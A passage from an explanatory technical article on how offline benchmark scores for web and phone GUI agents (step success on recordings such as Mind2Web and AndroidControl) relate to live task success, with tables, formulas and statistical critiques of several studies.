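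Earlier errors did not make Qwen3 models less accurate when they reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Agents that reason before each action may therefore be less affected by reading their own errors. But a mistake on a website also changes the page, and reasoning alone doesn't deselect a wrong time slot.

There is some evidence of self-conditioning on websites too. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from WebShop, a simplified shopping site, and judged that about 33% resembled self-conditioning. In one, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. They warn that judging individual steps in such runs is subjective.

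Self-conditioning doesn't change offline task success, because a single error already fails the task. It lowers step success when an agent works from its own history, so step success measured on recorded histories is too high.

Being able to correct mistakes raises an agent's chance of finishing a task. Suppose an agent gets 90% of steps right and notices and repairs half of its errors. Its effective step success is 95%, which raises its expected success on seven-step tasks from 48% to 70%. Offline task success gives no credit for such repairs. Repairs also take extra steps, so $n$ isn't fixed in a live run, and a long run may be the result of errors rather than their cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

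### Carrying the agent's own history forward

Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-S1*, proposed a test between recordings and live use, which they call semi-online performance. It uses recorded phone tasks from AndroidControl and works like this:

1. The agent sees the first recorded screen and writes its reasoning and an action.
2. If the action matches the human's, the program shows the next recorded screen. The agent's history now contains its own action and reasoning.
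3. If the action doesn't match, the run stops.

Suppose there are $N$ tasks, with $t_i$ steps in recording $i$, and the agent completes $s_i$ of them before the run stops. The two scores are

$$\text{progress} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_i}{t_i}, \qquad \text{task success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[s_i = t_i]$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[s_i = t_i]$ is 1 if the agent completed every step and 0 otherwise. Progress depends on where the first error falls. Agent A in the invented example would have a progress of 0 if it always failed at step 1 and 80% if it always failed at step 5, even though its step success would be the same in both cases.

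Semi-online task success is closer to the offline version than it may seem. In both tests, an agent that has matched the human at every step so far has the human's actions as its history. The semi-online test adds the agent's own reasoning to that history, which matters when the agent must note something on one screen and use it on another. The run ends at the first mismatch, so this test also doesn't show how an agent behaves after a mistake.

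The table compares the semi-online scores with ordinary step success on AndroidControl, which is measured using the recorded history. The last four rows show one base model, Qwen2.5VL-7B, before and after different kinds of training.

| Model | Step success, recorded history | Semi-online progress | Semi-online task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 72.5% | 28.1% | 14.0% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 69.2% | 17.1% | 10.6% |
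| OS-Genesis-7B | 44.4% | 7.6% | 3.0% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 29.8% | 14.3% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B, base model | 52.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% |
| Trained with recorded history | 59.0% | 18.3% | 10.5% |
| Trained with its own history | 66.8% | 30.6% | 16.0% |
| UI-S1-7B (imitation, then own history) | 68.2% | 32.4% | 16.3% |

UI-TARS-7B leads UI-S1-7B by 4.3 points on steps but trails it by 2.3 on finished tasks. This reversal is uncertain because, if the two models' successes were independent, a 2.3-point gap would reach twice its standard error only with about 1,900 tasks. The reversal is clearer for AgentCPM-GUI-8B, which leads UI-S1-7B by one point on steps but trails it by 5.7 on tasks, a gap that would reach the same threshold with fewer than 300 tasks. The largest reversal is between OS-Genesis and OS-Atlas, but a difference of that size may also reflect how each model handles the prompts and answer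 formats of the two tests.

AndroidControl's tasks average 5.5 steps, so the compounding formula predicts a task success of 17% for UI-TARS and 12% for UI-S1. Actual success should be higher because tasks vary in length and difficulty. UI-S1 does exceed its prediction, at 16.3%, but UI-TARS falls short, at 14.0%. A likely reason is that UI-TARS chooses actions less well when its history contains its own reasoning.

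The training results also support this. Reinforcement learning with the recorded history raised the base model's step success by 6.3 points and its task success by only 1.4. With the model's own history, the gains were 14.1 and 6.9 points. During this training, a program could replace a wrong action with the human's, so the run continued and the model also learned from later steps. The semi-online test does not allow this replacement.

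*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that continues after a mismatch. The agent's history contains its own action and reasoning for steps where it matched the human, and the recording for all other steps. This lets the program grade every step, but the agent still never sees its own errors.

With this mixed history, average step success over five test sets rose for all eight models in the main comparison, by up to 3.7 points, but fell by 0.8 points for a ninth model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The gains imply that a recorded history can also hold an agent back slightly, because it omits the agent's own correct reasoning. They came mainly on steps where the agent had been unreliable, including late steps in long tasks that depend on information from earlier screens. The extra context slightly hurt performance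 on steps that the agent already handled reliably.

### Independence on longer tasks

Many papers on long tasks still assume that errors compound across steps. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), for instance, describes how small error rates per step drive agents to "near-systematic failure" as tasks get longer. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption directly in *APIFlow-Bench*. Their agents send requests to simulated web services rather than clicking on pages. Each subtask appears both on its own and in a chain of up to 20, so the success rates of the individual subtasks can be used to predict the success rate of the whole chain.

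Multiplying the subtasks' separate success rates predicted the result for chains of two subtasks almost exactly (84.4% predicted, 84.3% measured). For chains of 20, the same method predicted 41.4%, but the 19 models averaged 74.4%.

Part of this gap comes from the grading. A chain passes if the final answer and state are right, along with any earlier results they depend on, so an agent can skip some of the intermediate work. Successful runs on the longest chains had a median of only 14 calls. The 33-point gap is therefore an upper estimate of how much errors cluster. The comparison also covers just nine simulated worlds, because Wan and colleagues excluded two in which no model passed most of the longer chains.

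The failures were clustered. In 169 of the failed runs on those nine worlds (77%), the agent did everything correctly except deliver the final answer in the required form, and 167 of those runs came from just two worlds. Wan and colleagues conclude that a longer chain makes the agent more likely to meet the one part it can't do, rather than adding the same risk of failure at every step.

The simple formula works well on some of Qu and colleagues' data. On 419 phone tasks averaging 8.2 steps, they pooled up to 512 attempts at each step, apparently counting a step as right if any attempt was. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking got 87.75% of steps and 33.7% of tasks right, and the formula predicts 34% of tasks. GUI-Owl-7B got 82.0% of steps and 23.6% of tasks right, compared with a predicted 20% of tasks. The errors that remain after so many attempts seem to be spread fairly evenly over tasks. They may come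 from individual steps, such as those with a disputable label, rather than from tasks that are hard throughout.

The assumption of constant step accuracy also fails, but less dramatically than the arithmetic experiment might suggest. Qu and colleagues found no fixed number of steps after which agents fail abruptly. Two models trained to operate apps stayed fairly stable well into a task, while the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking declined steadily from about the fifth step.

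The kind of work also matters. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, gave ten open models tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. On programming tasks, the average share of each task completed fell from 0.90 to 0.44 as the tasks got longer. On document tasks, it barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. If the error rate per step were constant, we would expect both averages to fall, unless the longer document tasks needed few extra steps from the agent.

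Khanal and colleagues expect correlated errors to make reliability fall faster as tasks get longer, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. That is right if the confusion lowers the agent's average step success. If the average stays the same, correlation makes reliability fall more slowly, as agent B shows. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent compounding as a useful baseline rather than an established law. It describes actual runs as either going well or going badly wrong, for reasons researchers can't yet predict.

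## Valid actions that a recording marks as wrong

A recording shows one way to do a task, but most tasks have several. A shopper who wants black shoes in size 10 can filter by color first or by size first, and the recording contains only one order. An agent that picks the other order fails the step and therefore the task. The examples below are based on cases described by Shen and colleagues and by Röder and colleagues.

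| Recorded action | Agent's action | Why the step fails |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a color filter | Choose a size filter | Different element |
| Click the "next page" button | Click the number of the next page | Different element |
| Tick a price-range checkbox | Click the link beside it, which has the same effect | Different element |
| Open the "Shoes" category to buy Nike shoes | Open the Nike brand page | Different element |
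| Type into a text field | Click the field, planning to type next | Right element, wrong operation |

The acceptable set doesn't help with the first four, because it covers only elements nested inside one another. In the last case, the agent can't type the text, because the grader moves on to the human's next page, where the text is already in the field. On a working site, clicking the field before typing does no harm. In one WebArena task, ScribeAgent clicked the search box, typed the product's name and pressed Enter. A Mind2Web recording would treat the click and the typing as a single step.

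### More correct steps, no finished tasks

ScribeAgent was not trained on Mind2Web, so it hadn't learned the dataset's conventions. Shen and colleagues compared it with HTML-T5-XL, a model built to read web-page code and fine-tuned on Mind2Web. The table shows element accuracy, step success and offline task success for HTML-T5-XL and the larger, 32-billion-parameter ScribeAgent model.

| Split | HTML-T5-XL (element / step / task) | ScribeAgent-Large (element / step / task) |
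|---|---|---|
| Cross-Task | 60.6% / 57.8% / 10.3% | 53.5% / 51.2% / 0% |
| Cross-Website | 47.6% / 42.9% / 5.6% | 53.4% / 51.3% / 2.3% |
| Cross-Domain | 50.2% / 48.3% / 5.1% | 53.3% / 51.2% / 0% |

On new domains, ScribeAgent scored about three points higher than HTML-T5-XL on both element accuracy and step success, but it finished none of the 912 tasks, while HTML-T5-XL finished about 47. If ScribeAgent's errors had fallen at random, it would have finished about eight tasks of seven steps each, according to the compounding formula. The probability of finishing none would then be below one in a thousand, so some kind of error must have recurred in nearly every task.

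Shen and colleagues inspected the failures and found three main causes. ScribeAgent chose an element nested inside the labeled one, chose a different element with the same function, or split typing into a click followed by typing. Splitting typing this way can make many tasks count as failures while lowering step success only slightly. Typing makes up about 12% of steps on the Cross-Website split, so getting all of it wrong lowers step success by at most about 12 points. But if typing steps were spread at random, about 60% of seven-step tasks would contain at least one and would therefore be marked as failed.

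These causes don't fully explain the result. ScribeAgent's operation F1 on new domains was only 54.7%, and about 84% of the steps are clicks, so the grader credited it with a click on at most 65% of the recorded clicks. Choosing a nested or duplicate element doesn't change the operation, and splitting an action affects only typing steps, so something else must have gone wrong on at least a third of the clicks, perhaps in converting ScribeAgent's answers to Mind2Web's format.

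ScribeAgent also has no operation for selecting from a menu. It can only click, type or press a combination of keys. ScribeAgent therefore failed every menu step, unless the conversion turned some of its answers into selections.

Qu and colleagues deal with such mismatches on phone tasks by grading only the steps where the agent's predicted action exists in both the agent's set of actions and the benchmark's. This avoids penalizing an agent for an action that the benchmark can't represent. But it also excludes some real mistakes from grading, such as going back a page for no reason when the benchmark has no "back" action. They limit this effect by reporting results only where at least 95% of steps qualify.

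Shen and colleagues list GPT-4's results on new domains as 21.6% element accuracy and 18.6% step success, but Deng and colleagues report those figures for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's figures were 37.1% and 26.4%, measured on 50 tasks. ScribeAgent's lead over GPT-4 is therefore about 16 points in element accuracy, not 32, and 25 points in step success, not 33.

ScribeAgent can help finish tasks despite a score of zero on recordings. Combined with GPT-4o, it completed 53.0% of WebArena's tasks. GPT-4o contributed a lot to this result by rewriting the task in more detail, choosing among ScribeAgent's proposals and deciding when to stop. But when GPT-4o also proposed the actions, the success rate was only 34.2%, compared with 51.3% when the smaller ScribeAgent model proposed them.

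### Relaxing the labels

Shen and colleagues then graded ScribeAgent again with looser rules. Besides nested elements, they accepted any element with the same tag and text as the labeled one. They also converted ScribeAgent's clicks on text fields into typing. In this test the model wrote out its target from the page's code, without the ranker. These are the results for the larger model.

| Split | Element accuracy, original / relaxed | Step success, original / relaxed | Task success, original / relaxed |
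|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Task | 38.0% / 58.0% | 35.6% / 52.0% | 0% / 5.7% |
| Cross-Website | 34.1% / 67.3% | 32.5% / 59.8% | 0% / 11.8% |
| Cross-Domain | 39.4% / 62.0% | 37.3% / 52.9% | 0% / 10.8% |

Shen and colleagues describe an average increase of 8% in task success and element accuracy. In their figures, task success rose by about eight points on average over both model sizes and all three splits, but element accuracy rose by about 25 points.

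These gains apply only to direct generation. With the ranker, where ScribeAgent had led HTML-T5-XL, Shen and colleagues relaxed only the rule on nested elements, and task success on new domains stayed at zero. Comparing ScribeAgent's 10.8% under the relaxed rules with HTML-T5-XL's 5.1% would also be unfair, because those rules might have raised HTML-T5-XL's score too.

The relaxed score can also be too generous. A page of hotel results may have twenty "Book" buttons with the same tag and text, and the matching rule gives full credit to an agent that books the wrong hotel. Because the original rules reject valid duplicates, the true share of valid choices could lie anywhere between the two scores. Narrowing that range would require checking a sample of the newly accepted actions by hand or carrying them out on a working site.

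### Accepting steps in either order

Röder and colleagues looked for alternatives within the recordings. If an element that the human used at one step also appears on the page at another step of the same task, it may be a valid choice there too. They searched for such elements using CSS selectors, which are short expressions that identify an element in the page's code. They accepted an alternative when the order of the steps made no difference.

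That condition is needed because the Reserve button in the restaurant example might be on the page from the start. A program that checked only whether the button was present would then let an agent reserve a table before choosing the time.

Accepting the alternatives improved results by up to 8.3%, depending on the model, but this probably covers only a small part of the problem. When Röder and colleagues sorted Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors by hand, 11.4% involved a different use or order of filters, and another 39.2% were reasonable actions of other kinds, such as searching instead of filtering. Those other actions usually don't appear in the recording, so this method can't find them.

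Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the recorded action on 38.6% of steps when given a plain screenshot, with a model selecting the final action. If the hand-sorted errors are typical of its failures, accepting the filter cases would raise that figure by roughly 7 points, in line with the measured gains, and accepting every reasonable action would raise it by about 31. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 79 errors, so the share of errors that were reasonable actions, about half, is uncertain by some 11 points either way.

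### What step success implies about live success

Yang and colleagues put the problem in mathematical form. They define a state as everything the agent has to go on: the task, the page and the history. Each state has a set of valid actions that advance the task, and the recording contains one of them. On average over the recorded states, let

- $M$ be the probability that the agent takes the recorded action, which is its step success,
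- $\eta$ be the probability that it takes a valid action other than the recorded one.

The agent then acts validly with probability $M + \eta$. We can measure $M$ from a recording, but not $\eta$. An action that matches the recording is valid, but one that doesn't match could be either a mistake or a valid alternative.

Let $J$ be live task success and $H$ the maximum number of steps in a run. A fifth quantity, $C$, measures how far live runs stray from the recordings. If $d_t(s)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$ of a live run, and $d_\mu(s)$ is that state's share of the recorded steps, then

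$$C = \max_{t,\,s}\frac{d_t(s)}{d_\mu(s)}$$

The theorem gives a lower bound on live success:

$$J \;\ge\; 1 - H\,C\,(1 - M - \eta)$$

It assumes that every failed run contains at least one invalid action, and that the agent never reaches a state that is missing from the recordings. The proof is short:

1. Since every failure includes an invalid action, the probability of failure is at most the probability of at least one invalid action.
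2. That is at most the sum of the probabilities of an invalid action at each of the $H$ steps.
3. At any step, no state is more than $C$ times as likely as in the recordings, so the probability of an invalid action is at most $C$ times its recorded average.
4. That average is $1 - M - \eta$. Multiplying by $C$ and $H$ gives the bound on failure.

The bound is too loose to predict a success rate. Suppose every task has seven steps ($H$ = 7). All live runs start on a first page, but first pages make up only a seventh of the recorded steps, so $C$ is at least 7 even for an agent that follows every recording exactly. The bound is then above zero only if the agent takes a valid action on more than 98% of recorded steps. Comparing each live step only with recorded steps at the same position would remove the extra factor of seven and lower this threshold to 86%.

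GUI-Libra-8B, the best agent Yang and colleagues tested on their corrected version of Mind2Web, had an average step success of 50.5%. Its step success would reach 98% only if about 96% of its mismatches were valid alternatives.

The assumptions are also hard to meet. If a dataset has one recording per task, an agent that filters by size before color immediately reaches a page that isn't in the data. $C$ is undefined there, so the valid alternatives that $\eta$ is supposed to count break one of the theorem's assumptions, except at the last step of a task. Several different recordings of each task would reduce this problem. The other assumption fails when a site blocks an agent that has done nothing wrong, for example with a CAPTCHA.

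The recorded action itself isn't always valid. Yang and colleagues estimate that about 20% of AndroidControl's steps have the wrong action type or coordinates. They removed 102 of the 500 steps in their sample for this reason.

The theorem is more useful for showing how an agent can score better offline but perform worse on live websites. Yang and colleagues give an example with one decision and three possible actions.

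| | Recorded action | Other valid action | Invalid action | Offline score | Live success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20% | 70% | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| Second agent | 40% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 50% |

The second agent has a higher offline score because it matches the recording twice as often, but it fails live five times as often. The grader marks valid alternatives and mistakes alike as wrong, so the score doesn't show that this agent takes fewer valid alternatives and makes more mistakes. Offline scores rank agents reliably only if $\eta$ is small or similar for all of them. An agent fine-tuned on a dataset probably has a smaller $\eta$ there than a prompted one, so comparisons between the two are especially doubtful.

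Yang and colleagues describe two other reasons an offline score can fail to predict an agent's behavior. Small errors can lead the agent to pages unlike any in the recordings, where the score is a poor guide to what it will do. Training an agent to match recordings can also make it less flexible, so it recovers poorly when something unexpected happens.

One reinforcement learning method tries to make training less sensitive to valid actions that the recording marks as wrong. The model proposes eight actions for the same state, and training penalizes those that don't match the recording. The method weakens this penalty when few of the eight match, because the mismatches are then more likely to include valid alternatives. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the penalty has 69% of its normal strength if one proposal matches and its full strength if at least three do.

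The change raised that model's success on AndroidWorld from 39.1% to 42.6%, or four more tasks out of 115, and on a smaller version of WebArena from 22.2% to 24.4%. Its step success on the corrected Mind2Web rose by only 0.9 points. The larger gains on working apps and sites are consistent with training having penalized valid actions, but the differences are small. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues chose settings that leave the penalty almost unchanged, so the change may not help every model.

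### Is offline task success a lower bound?

A common claim is that offline task success is a lower bound on live task success. The reasoning is that an agent that matches a whole recording could do the same on the live site, and would also finish some tasks by other routes. Under ideal conditions, this is correct. If $p_t$ is the probability that the agent matches step $t$ of an $n$-step recording, given the human's page and history, then

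$$S = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n \;\le\; J$$

The product $S$ is the agent's expected offline success on the task. If the live site behaves exactly as it did during the recording, $S$ is also the probability that a live run follows the recording from start to finish. Successful runs by other routes can only add to $J$. The argument doesn't involve $C$ or $\eta$ and works even for agents with low scores, but it rests on several premises.

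Most Mind2Web recordings probably do complete the task, since Deng and colleagues checked them all. Still, Röder and colleagues attributed 7.6% of the errors they classified to suspected faults in the labels or screenshots.

An action scored as correct usually has the right effect, but the standard rules can accept a wrong one, such as a click on the heart icon inside a product card or a search for "Denver to Boston" instead of "Boston to Denver". Relaxed labels can add more of these errors. For example, if the human filtered by color and then by size, the grader may accept either filter at the first step. An agent that chooses size both times then passes offline, because the recorded page at the second step already has the color filter applied. On the live site, the same agent would leave the color filter unset.

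The weakest premise is that the live site shows the same pages and options as the recording. Mind2Web's recordings leave out pop-ups and CAPTCHAs, and websites have changed since 2023. Some offline tests also give the agent help that it can't get on a live site. For example, *Why Generate a Click?* positions the screenshot so that the correct element is in view.

An offline test ends when the recording does, so the agent never has to recognize that it has finished. On a live site, an agent that continues after the last recorded step might undo its work or place an order twice.

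If a pop-up or a redesigned page takes the agent off the recorded route, its own mistakes there can also lead to more mistakes.

Live success can therefore be higher or lower than offline task success. If $u$ is the share of tasks that the agent fails offline but finishes live, and $d$ the share that it passes offline but fails live, then

$$J = S + u - d$$

An agent that passes only 5% of tasks offline can lose at most five points this way, since $d$ can't be larger than $S$. Even a few successes by other routes will outweigh that loss. Zheng and colleagues' agent, for example, finished more tasks on live sites than on recordings. Such results don't show that the bound will hold for stronger agents.

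Suppose that, on live websites, an agent fails a quarter of the tasks it passed offline because of changed pages and pop-ups, but completes a fifth of the tasks it failed offline by routes that differ from the recording. An agent with 4% offline task success would then complete 22% of tasks live, while one with 60% would complete 53%. At these rates, live success is lower than offline success when offline success exceeds 44%.

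## Whether scores on recordings predict results on live websites

Agents that match more recorded steps tend to finish more tasks on live websites, but there are large exceptions. In a 2024 test of 90 tasks, the automatic agent with the best score on recordings finished the fewest tasks live. Later studies report correlations from weak to very strong, but most used phone apps, and few compared more than about a dozen agents. Step scores are more dependable for comparing two versions of the same agent, though the worse version can still score higher.

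### Ninety tasks, recorded and live

Zheng and colleagues tested agents twice on 30 tasks from each of Mind2Web's three test splits, once on the recordings and once on the live sites. None of the tasks required logging in. In the live test, a program passed each page to the agent and carried out the agent's actions in a real browser. A person watched every run, decided whether the agent had completed the task, and blocked actions with real consequences, such as placing an order.

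The three automatic agents were FLAN-T5-XL, fine-tuned on Mind2Web; GPT-4, which read only the page's code; and GPT-4V, which picked its target from text choices. In a fourth condition, people located the elements that GPT-4V described. The table shows the share of tasks completed, with the number out of 90 in parentheses.

| Agent | Recordings, no errors | Recordings, one error allowed | Live websites |
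|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL | 4.4% (4) | 24.4% (22) | 8.9% (8) |
| GPT-4 | 1.1% (1) | 12.2% (11) | 13.3% (12) |
| GPT-4V, text choices | 3.3% (3) | 12.2% (11) | 37.8% (34) |
| GPT-4V, human grounding | 13.3% (12) | 27.8% (25) | 51.1% (46) |

All four agents finished more tasks live than on the recordings. GPT-4V with text choices passed only three recordings, so at least 31 of its 34 live successes were on tasks it had failed on the recordings. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to valid routes that the recordings leave out, although some of it may come from mistakes the agents corrected during the live runs.

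The pairing isn't exact because the researchers updated the dates in tasks such as flight searches. When a website had changed too much for a task to work, they also replaced it with another task from the same split.

FLAN-T5-XL beat GPT-4V by only one task on the strict recorded score, which is too small a difference to show which agent is better. But it also had higher step success on all three full splits, by 2 to 13 points, and passed twice as many recordings when one error was allowed. On live sites, however, it finished 8 tasks and GPT-4V finished 34. Even if the two agents never finished the same task, equally good agents would produce a split that uneven less than once in ten thousand tries.

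GPT-4's live lead over FLAN-T5-XL is only four tasks, so it is much weaker evidence. Even if GPT-4 finished every task that FLAN-T5-XL did and four more, a split that uneven would arise by chance 12.5% of the time between equally good agents. The live test therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 is the better agent. But it does make it unlikely that FLAN-T5-XL is more than about five points better on live websites, even though its step success was 9 to 21 points higher.

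Allowing one error per task brings the recorded score close to the live score only for GPT-4 (11 tasks against 12). The recorded score is still 14 tasks above the live score for FLAN-T5-XL and 23 below it for GPT-4V with text choices. Allowing an error also makes short tasks especially easy to pass. People needed at most four actions for 37 of the 90 tasks, and an agent would pass a one-action task whatever it did.

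A likely reason FLAN-T5-XL did poorly on live websites is that it was trained on recordings in which every earlier action was correct. A single wrong step on a live site can therefore leave it on a page unlike any it was trained on.

All four agents succeeded less often on live websites as tasks got longer. The gap between human grounding and grounding by text choices also widened on longer tasks. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to grounding errors that carry over into later steps, an effect that tests on recordings can't measure.

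### Correlations on phone apps

Other researchers have compared offline and live scores across several models and reported R², the share of the variation in live success that a straight-line fit to the offline scores accounts for. An R² of 1 means every model lies on the line, and 0 means the line accounts for none of the variation.

Lu and colleagues used AndroidWorld's phone tasks as the live test. Their semi-online score, which keeps the agent's own actions and reasoning in its history until the first mismatch with the recording, had an R² of 0.934 with AndroidWorld results. For ordinary step scores on two sets of recorded phone tasks, the R² was 0.470 (AndroidControl) and 0.398 (GUI Odyssey). AgentCPM-GUI-8B and UI-S1-7B matched almost the same share of AndroidControl steps (69.2% and 68.2%), but the first finished 16.4% of AndroidWorld tasks and the second 34.0%.

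The figure of 0.934 depends heavily on which models it covers. The paper's tables list all the scores needed to calculate R² for nine agents with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Across those nine, R² is about 0.71 for the semi-online score and 0.50 for AndroidControl steps. Without one agent, OS-Genesis, R² rises to 0.89 for the semi-online score and hardly changes for AndroidControl steps, so the semi-online score has the higher R² in both cases.

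Most of that advantage comes from three agents that did far better than the rest on both the semi-online and the live test. Among the other six, the correlation between semi-online and live scores is about zero. The semi-online score was therefore useful for identifying the strong agents but not for ranking the weak ones, whose live scores differ by less than ten points and are noisy with only 116 tasks. Five of the nine agents are also versions of a single base model, and two of the three strong ones were trained in a way that closely resembles the semi-online test.

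The same nine agents also have scores on MiniWoB++, a set of small web pages. Those scores correlate more strongly with the semi-online score (R² of about 0.75) than with AndroidControl step scores (about 0.42), so the semi-online score's advantage isn't limited to phone apps. But MiniWoB++ pages are much simpler than real websites.

In May 2026, Qu and colleagues made a similar comparison with six models. Their semi-online test continues after a mismatch, so they could compare its step score directly with the ordinary one.

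| Model | Step success, recorded history | Step success, semi-online | AndroidWorld tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 56.7% | 55.9% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 60.4% | 62.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 74.1% | 76.2% | 65.9% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 65.5% | 67.4% | 66.4% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 71.0% | 71.7% | 67.0% |
| **R² with AndroidWorld** | **0.48** | **0.62** | |

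Six models are too few to settle much. R² would have to exceed about 0.66 to rule out no relationship at the usual 5% threshold, and neither score reaches that. The two scores rank the models identically, except that Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking change places. Without Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the semi-online score loses its advantage, with an R² of 0.65 against 0.67 for the ordinary score. Qu and colleagues describe the semi-online score as an approximation that doesn't replace live testing.

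Individual models can be far from the line. Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking matched fewer recorded steps than Qwen2.5-VL-3B but finished four times as many tasks. Among the top models, UI-Venus-Navi-72B led GUI-Owl-7B by almost nine points on recorded steps, but the two finished almost the same number of tasks.

Live scores vary with the setup too. Yang and colleagues report a score of 3.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on AndroidWorld, while Lu and colleagues report 5.0% and Qu and colleagues report 13.0%. In Yang and colleagues' tests, adding a module that summarized each step raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 30.4% to 39.1%. A correlation based on live scores from different setups would partly reflect differences in the prompts and helper programs rather than in the models.

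Yang and colleagues avoided this by following their own 3- and 7-billion-parameter models through reinforcement learning. They tested intermediate versions, or checkpoints, on AndroidControl recordings and on AndroidWorld. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.76 (R² = 0.58). It was 0.89 for checkpoints trained with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model and 0.63 for those trained without it. This fits their theorem that offline scores become less informative as live runs stray from the recordings.

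The reported p-values imply about 14 checkpoints in each group. With so few, a difference as large as that between 0.89 and 0.63 would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the checkpoints were independent, which checkpoints from the same training run are not. The training curves are better evidence that the penalty matters. Without it, the reward for matching recorded actions kept rising during training while performance on both test sets got worse.

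### Thirteen agents on live websites

Offline and live results in the same paper aren't always comparable. *UItron* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports offline results for its model before reinforcement learning and live results for the version after it, so the two sets of scores come from different agents.

Yang and colleagues report scores for 13 browser agents on both the corrected Mind2Web recordings and Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, so the two sets of scores can be compared. Each live score below is an average over two language models that judged the runs. The three GPT agents use UGround to locate elements.

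| Agent | Step success on recordings | Live task success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 + UGround | 47.0% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1 + UGround | 40.1% | 29.7% |
| GUI-Libra-8B | 50.5% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 47.6% | 26.8% |
| GUI-Libra-4B | 50.0% | 25.7% |
| GUI-Libra-7B | 46.5% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o + UGround | 36.2% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 41.2% | 21.7% |
| GUI-Libra-3B | 42.7% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.8% | 19.3% |
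| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.5% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 44.9% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 23.4% | 4.8% |

R² across all 13 agents is about 0.54, but much of that comes from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which is far behind on both tests. Without it, R² falls to 0.19, which could be due to chance. Recorded steps can therefore identify a very weak agent, but they are little help in ranking the rest.

Step scores and live results are more closely related among agents of the same kind. For the ten agents that use a single model throughout, R² is 0.77, or 0.48 without the weakest agent. The three GPT agents fit less well because they finished more live tasks than their step scores would suggest. GPT-4o with UGround scored 8.7 points lower than Qwen2.5-VL-32B on steps but 10.8 points higher on live tasks, and it scored higher under both judges. GPT-4o may have taken more valid actions that differ from the recording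 or recovered better from mistakes, but the scores don't show which.

Four of the agents are GUI-Libra models, which Yang and colleagues trained from four of the Qwen models in the table. Comparing each with the model it started from gives a much more consistent picture:

| Model size | Gain in step success | Gain in live task success |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 19.3 points | 16.5 points |
| 7B | 14.0 points | 9.7 points |
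| 4B | 8.8 points | 4.0 points |
| 8B | 6.7 points | 8.7 points |

Recorded and live scores moved in the same direction every time. The size of the recorded gain was a less reliable guide to the size of the live gain, since the smallest gain in step success came with a larger live gain than one of the larger gains did. These are also large improvements from a full course of training, and smaller changes are harder to judge.

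### One change on several tests

*Why Generate a Click?* (October 2026) gives an example of a smaller change. Its classifiers choose the action when they are confident and otherwise leave it to the language model. The paper tests this on Mind2Web, GUIAct's recorded web tasks, MiniWoB++, and 174 tasks from WebArena's working copies of websites, but not on the live web. The table shows results at the looser of two confidence settings, averaged over three training runs.

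| Test | 4B model, alone / with classifiers | 8B model, alone / with classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web steps, Cross-Task | 46.2% / 47.6% | 50.4% / 50.2% |
| Mind2Web steps, Cross-Website | 40.9% / 44.0% | 44.5% / 46.3% |
| Mind2Web steps, Cross-Domain | 44.3% / 44.6% | 48.1% / 48.2% |
| GUIAct steps, single-step tasks | 84.1% / 82.9% | 84.4% / 82.8% |
| GUIAct steps, multi-step tasks | 56.1% / 54.2% | 58.8% / 56.9% |
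| MiniWoB++ tasks | 53.3% / 52.5% | 55.5% / 53.6% |
| WebArena tasks | 12.5% / 13.8% | 13.6% / 14.6% |

Results on unfamiliar Mind2Web websites favor adopting the classifiers, but results on GUIAct favor rejecting them. Task completion was also inconsistent, falling on MiniWoB++ and rising on WebArena.

The WebArena gain is small. The classifiers added one to four finished tasks out of 174 in each training run. The gain appeared in all six pairs of runs, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but all six used the same tasks.

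The gain also came entirely from familiar types of task. Before the test, the researchers trained both versions on demonstrations of 115 other WebArena tasks. Forty-seven of the test tasks had the same wording as one of these except for details, such as which product to add to a wish list. On those 47, success rose from 34.8% to 41.8% for the smaller model and from 33.3% to 36.9% for the larger. On the other 127, success fell from 4.2% to 3.4% for the smaller model and stayed at 6.3% for the larger.

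Better step success on unfamiliar websites did not bring more success on unfamiliar task types. These are different challenges, because WebArena's sites were the same in training and testing. Success on the unfamiliar task types was also so rare that the test could easily have missed a small improvement.

Results were more consistent in another of the paper's experiments, which trained the classifiers and the language model together instead of adding classifiers to a finished model. On its own, the jointly trained language model had lower step success on all seven recorded test sets, by 0.5 to 4.9 points, and finished fewer WebArena tasks at both sizes (11.5% instead of 12.5%, and 11.1% instead of 13.6%). A change in scores in the same direction across several different sets of recordings probably predicts finished tasks better than a gain on one set.

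### Where step scores remain useful

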